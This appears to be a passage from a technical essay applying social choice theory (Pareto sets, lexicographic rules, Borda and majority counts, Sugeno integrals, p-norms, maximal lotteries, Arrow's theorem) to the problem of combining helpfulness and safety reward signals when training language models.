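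If both levels and gaps can be compared across signals, the sum, the minimum and any Choquet integral are all available. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that a few further conditions narrow the choice to essentially two rules: the sum, and leximin, which compares the lowest values and breaks ties by the next lowest. One condition is that a signal on which all responses tie must not affect the ranking. This is the independence condition of additive models, so a developer who believes the criteria interact should reject it.

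### Keeping every undominated response

The safest course is to remove a response only if another response beats it on at least one signal and matches or beats it on the rest. The remaining responses form the Pareto set, which stays the same under any increasing rescaling of the individual signals.

Pareto dominance often leaves several responses to choose from, and their number rises quickly as signals are added. If signals rank 16 responses independently and at random, the Pareto set contains 3.4 responses on average with two signals, 6.5 with three and 11.9 with five. A short list is still useful if someone can answer questions about it, because every pair of responses left on it involves a trade-off between signals.

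Relaxing transitivity gains very little beyond this. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, studied rules that use only which option is better in each state of the world, which has the same form as comparing options on each criterion. If only strict preference has to be transitive, there is a single group of states such that an option better than another in all of them is strictly preferred to it, and an option worse in any of them is not. If no state counts for more than another, the group contains every state and only Pareto dominance is left.

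Voting weights can hide such a group. In an example from Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, two voters have weights of 0.4 each, four have 0.05 each, and one option ranks above another only if its supporters' weights total more than 0.7. The two large voters together have 0.8, but either one with all four small voters has only 0.6, so the small voters have no influence despite their positive weights.

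### Putting one signal first

Fargier and Perny also show that if the ranking must be complete and fully transitive, and there are at least three distinct levels, the rule has to be lexicographic. It compares options on the most important state, goes to the next state only if the options tie, and so on. They call this a counterpart of a theorem that Fishburn proved for criteria in 1975.

A lexicographic rule avoids the need for a common scale by putting the signals in order of priority. But if safety comes first, the smallest difference in safety outweighs any difference in helpfulness. Reward models return scores with many decimals, so exact ties are very rare and helpfulness would almost never affect the result. Noise in the safety model would determine much of the ranking.

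Treating small differences as ties seems a natural repair, but it brings the cycles back. Suppose safety scores within 1 point count as tied, and three responses have these scores:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 |
| C | 1.6 | 1 |

Suppose response A beats B and B beats C on helpfulness, but C beats A on safety. These preferences form a cycle. Fixed bands, such as "dangerous", "borderline" and "safe", avoid the cycle because every response belongs to exactly one band. However, the developer has to choose the boundaries, and a boundary on Bradley–Terry scores means something different for every prompt.

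Scholars disagree about whether one criterion deserves such priority, even where the criteria are familiar. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) reviews debates over how to choose between scientific theories and between engineering designs. Weber would let fruitfulness dictate the choice of theory, while Scott and Antonsson consider it irrational to let one criterion dictate an engineering decision. For AI systems, strict priority is easiest to defend when the first signal has only a few levels and each step between them is serious.

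### Majority and Borda counts

Majority voting works well when the signals' rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the responses can be placed along a line so that each signal ranks them lower the further they are in either direction from its top-ranked response. For example, responses to a medical question might run from frank to cautious, with helpfulness ranking the frankest highest, safety the most cautious, and tone one in between. With single-peaked rankings, an odd number of signals and no ties, majority voting gives a transitive ranking, and the median of the signals' top-ranked responses wins. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. A developer can run the same test on saved responses before relying on majority voting.

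Weights mean little under majority voting. With three signals and no ties, weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 give the same decisions as equal weights, because any two signals outvote the third.

The Borda count gives a response one point from each signal for every other response it beats on that signal. It always produces a ranking, but the result depends on which other responses are present. In another example from Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, restated for signals, helpfulness and safety both rank four responses B, A, C, D, while style ranks them A, C, D, B.

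| Responses compared | Points for A | Points for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 1 | 2 | B |
| A, B, C and D | 7 | 6 | A |

Adding C and D changes the winner from B to A, although C and D are worse than A on every signal. They help A because they rank below A but above B on style.

Gordienko and colleagues found the same instability when they added one model, Llama-2, to a list of fifteen. On world history, Llama-2 was the least accurate model. It was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude-3-Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 overtook Claude-3-Opus in the overall ranking. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

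A developer can prevent this by counting wins against a fixed set of reference responses, as quantile normalization does. New candidates then can't affect each other's scores, but the scores can still depend on the choice of reference set. Fargier and Perny suggest a simpler version with one reference option, counting the states in which each option is at least as good as the reference. This method is also transitive, but it ignores how far above or below the reference an option is.

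### Minimum, maximum and the Sugeno integral

Suppose a policy team can't measure gaps but can match levels. It might judge that a borderline safety level is as bad as a barely useful answer, and that a fully safe response is as good as an excellent one. Both signals can then use one ordered list of grades, such as bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. Ranking responses by their lowest grade requires nothing more, and neither does ranking them by their highest. (These are the two extreme Choquet integrals.)

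The Sugeno integral lies between them. It uses a capacity ν, as the Choquet integral does, but the capacity assigns each set of criteria a grade instead of a number:

S = the highest, over all sets A, of min(ν(A), lowest grade among the criteria in A)

Suppose ν is "fair" for helpfulness alone, "good" for safety alone and "excellent" for both together. A response with excellent helpfulness and poor safety gets "fair" from helpfulness alone and "poor" from the other two sets, so its overall grade is "fair". Raising its safety from poor to fair doesn't change the overall grade, but raising it to good makes the overall grade "good".

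Couceiro, Dubois and colleagues, in *Decision-making with Sugeno integrals*, give each criterion its own levels and its own function for mapping them onto the shared grades. They describe this aggregation as non-compensatory. If reducing one criterion to its worst level makes an option worse, the option's original overall grade was no higher than its grade on that criterion. With few grades, many responses tie.

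The importance of a criterion must be expressed in the same grades used to rate responses. A response with excellent helpfulness and poor safety beats one that is fair on both if helpfulness alone has a capacity of "good", but loses if that capacity is "poor". The developer must therefore decide what grade excellent helpfulness deserves when safety is poor, because separate rankings of responses and criteria don't determine it.

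### Products of scores

Multiplying a response's scores together removes the problem of units. If two responses score (2, 3) and (4, 1), their products are 6 and 4. Multiplying the first signal by 10 changes the products to 60 and 40, and the first response still ranks higher.

When scores are multiplied together, the weights are exponents, as in s₁^0.7 × s₂^0.3, and they don't depend on units either. With these exponents, a 3% rise in the first score roughly offsets a 7% fall in the second, whether the scores are in points or thousandths of a point.

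This works only if each signal has a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to the second signal changes the two products to 26 and 44, which reverses the order. Raw Bradley–Terry scores contain an arbitrary constant, so their products are meaningless. Other increasing rescalings can also reverse the order. Squaring the first signal in the original example gives 12 and 16, so the second response wins. Squaring a signal has the same effect as doubling its exponent, so the order of each signal's scores isn't enough to identify the exponents.

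Probabilities do have a natural zero. Bayesian statisticians rank rival theories by multiplying each theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Gaertner reports Okasha's argument that this rule avoids Arrow's result mainly because it uses more than rankings. The log-sigmoid sum from the previous section is also a product of probabilities, written as a logarithm.

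### Pooled training is already a voting rule

Developers who never chose a voting rule may be using one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled choices of people who disagree ranks responses by Borda score. Here a response's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random rival. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response y equals its actual average win rate:

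Borda(y) = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

where σ is the logistic function. The right side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda score always comes with a higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a free score for every response, but the annotators need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. A majority prefers blue to each of the others, but red wins the Borda count 7 to 6. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward for red is 0.31 above that for blue. The model predicts that 58% of people choose red over blue, but only 40% do. Without green in the data, the fitted reward for blue would be 0.41 above that for red.

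Near-copies of an existing option have the same effect as added options. Each extra paraphrase of green would give red five more points and blue three. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

The result also applies to criteria. Suppose a developer trains one reward model on a mixture in which 60% of the comparisons ask which response is more helpful and 40% ask which is safer, with both kinds covering the same pairs. If the answers contain no errors, the model ranks responses by

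0.6 × (share of rivals beaten on helpfulness) + 0.4 × (share of rivals beaten on safety)

The weights are the proportions of the dataset, and the scale is each response's rank among the responses that happen to be in the dataset. A team could therefore set both while assembling the dataset, without realising it.

Small changes to the training procedure change which voting rule it follows. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that the model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. In the colour example, blue would come first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Halpern and colleagues trace further failures to limiting the kinds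 of reward function that the model can learn.

### Choosing the rule deliberately

Some researchers build the rule into training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Differential Voting, which uses training losses that approximate rules under which an option that beats every other one wins. *Projection Optimization* (2025) addresses several objectives directly and combines their rewards with a weighted p-norm, borrowed from welfare economics:

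total = (w₁r₁^p + … + wₙrₙ^p)^(1/p)

A weighted p-norm whose weights sum to 1 gives the weighted average at p = 1, approaches a weighted product as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum when p is very negative. If two responses have rewards of (4, 1) and (2, 2) and the signals have equal weights, the first response scores higher at p = 1, the two tie in the limit at 0, and the second scores higher for any negative p. Except in the product limit, changing one signal's unit can change which response scores higher, so a p-norm still requires a common scale and also requires choosing p.

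*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives a family of aggregation rules from six axioms of social choice theory. The rules combine different people's reward models, on the assumption that rewards can be compared between people. Applying them to criteria would require helpfulness and safety to be comparable in the same way.

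Game-theoretic methods use pairwise preferences, so they don't need scores. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other response, or mixture of responses, beats more than half the time. For the cycle between A, B and C, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes it as a target for RLHF, in place of the Borda rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that standard RLHF without a drift penalty always selects the response with the highest Borda score, whether or not the preferences form a cycle.

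Most of this work is about disagreement between people. A developer could treat each reward signal as an annotator, but a lottery over conflicting responses is then harder to defend. Randomly giving some users the frank answer and others the cautious one may be a compromise between two voters, but it doesn't make either answer a better balance of helpfulness and safety.

### Are Arrow's conditions too strong for criteria?

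Several philosophers and engineers think Arrow's theorem has little relevance to criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes Hurley's objection to universality, the requirement that a rule cover every combination of rankings. A person can change their mind about given options, but a moral criterion ranks them only one way, so a rule for combining criteria needn't meet this requirement. The objection is less convincing for reward signals, because they rank new responses on every prompt and the developer needs one rule for all prompts.

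Scott and Antonsson argue that engineering criteria usually have a simple form, such as "less is better", which should make the rankings single-peaked. Gaertner answers with an example of four alternatives of increasing power, judged on weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. Each criterion has a simple form, but the rankings are a, b, c, d by weight, c, b, d, a by power-to-weight ratio, and d, a, b, c by cost. A majority of the criteria rank a above b, b above c, c above d, and d above a.

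The better reply is to use more information than the rankings Arrow's framework allows. A developer who has only rankings today can often collect more. Okasha recommends this for choosing between scientific theories, but Stegenga objects that in most interesting cases scientists have only rankings that they can't compare across criteria. Gaertner and Wüthrich propose making the criteria comparable by grading theories on each one with the same set of qualitative verdicts.

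Stegenga's objection applies to the reward signals a developer starts with, but the developer can overcome it by collecting more data. Comparing one person's welfare with another's is hard partly because nobody experiences both, whereas a single rater can judge both helpfulness and safety and say whether a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. If the rater's answers fit an additive model, they show which differences on one criterion equal which differences on another, and a sum requires this comparability. Arrow's framework then no longer applies, because the answers add information that the separate signals did not contain.

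That works for one rater. With several raters, the developer must also compare one rater's gaps with another's, and the questions that put the criteria on a common scale don't do the same for the raters.
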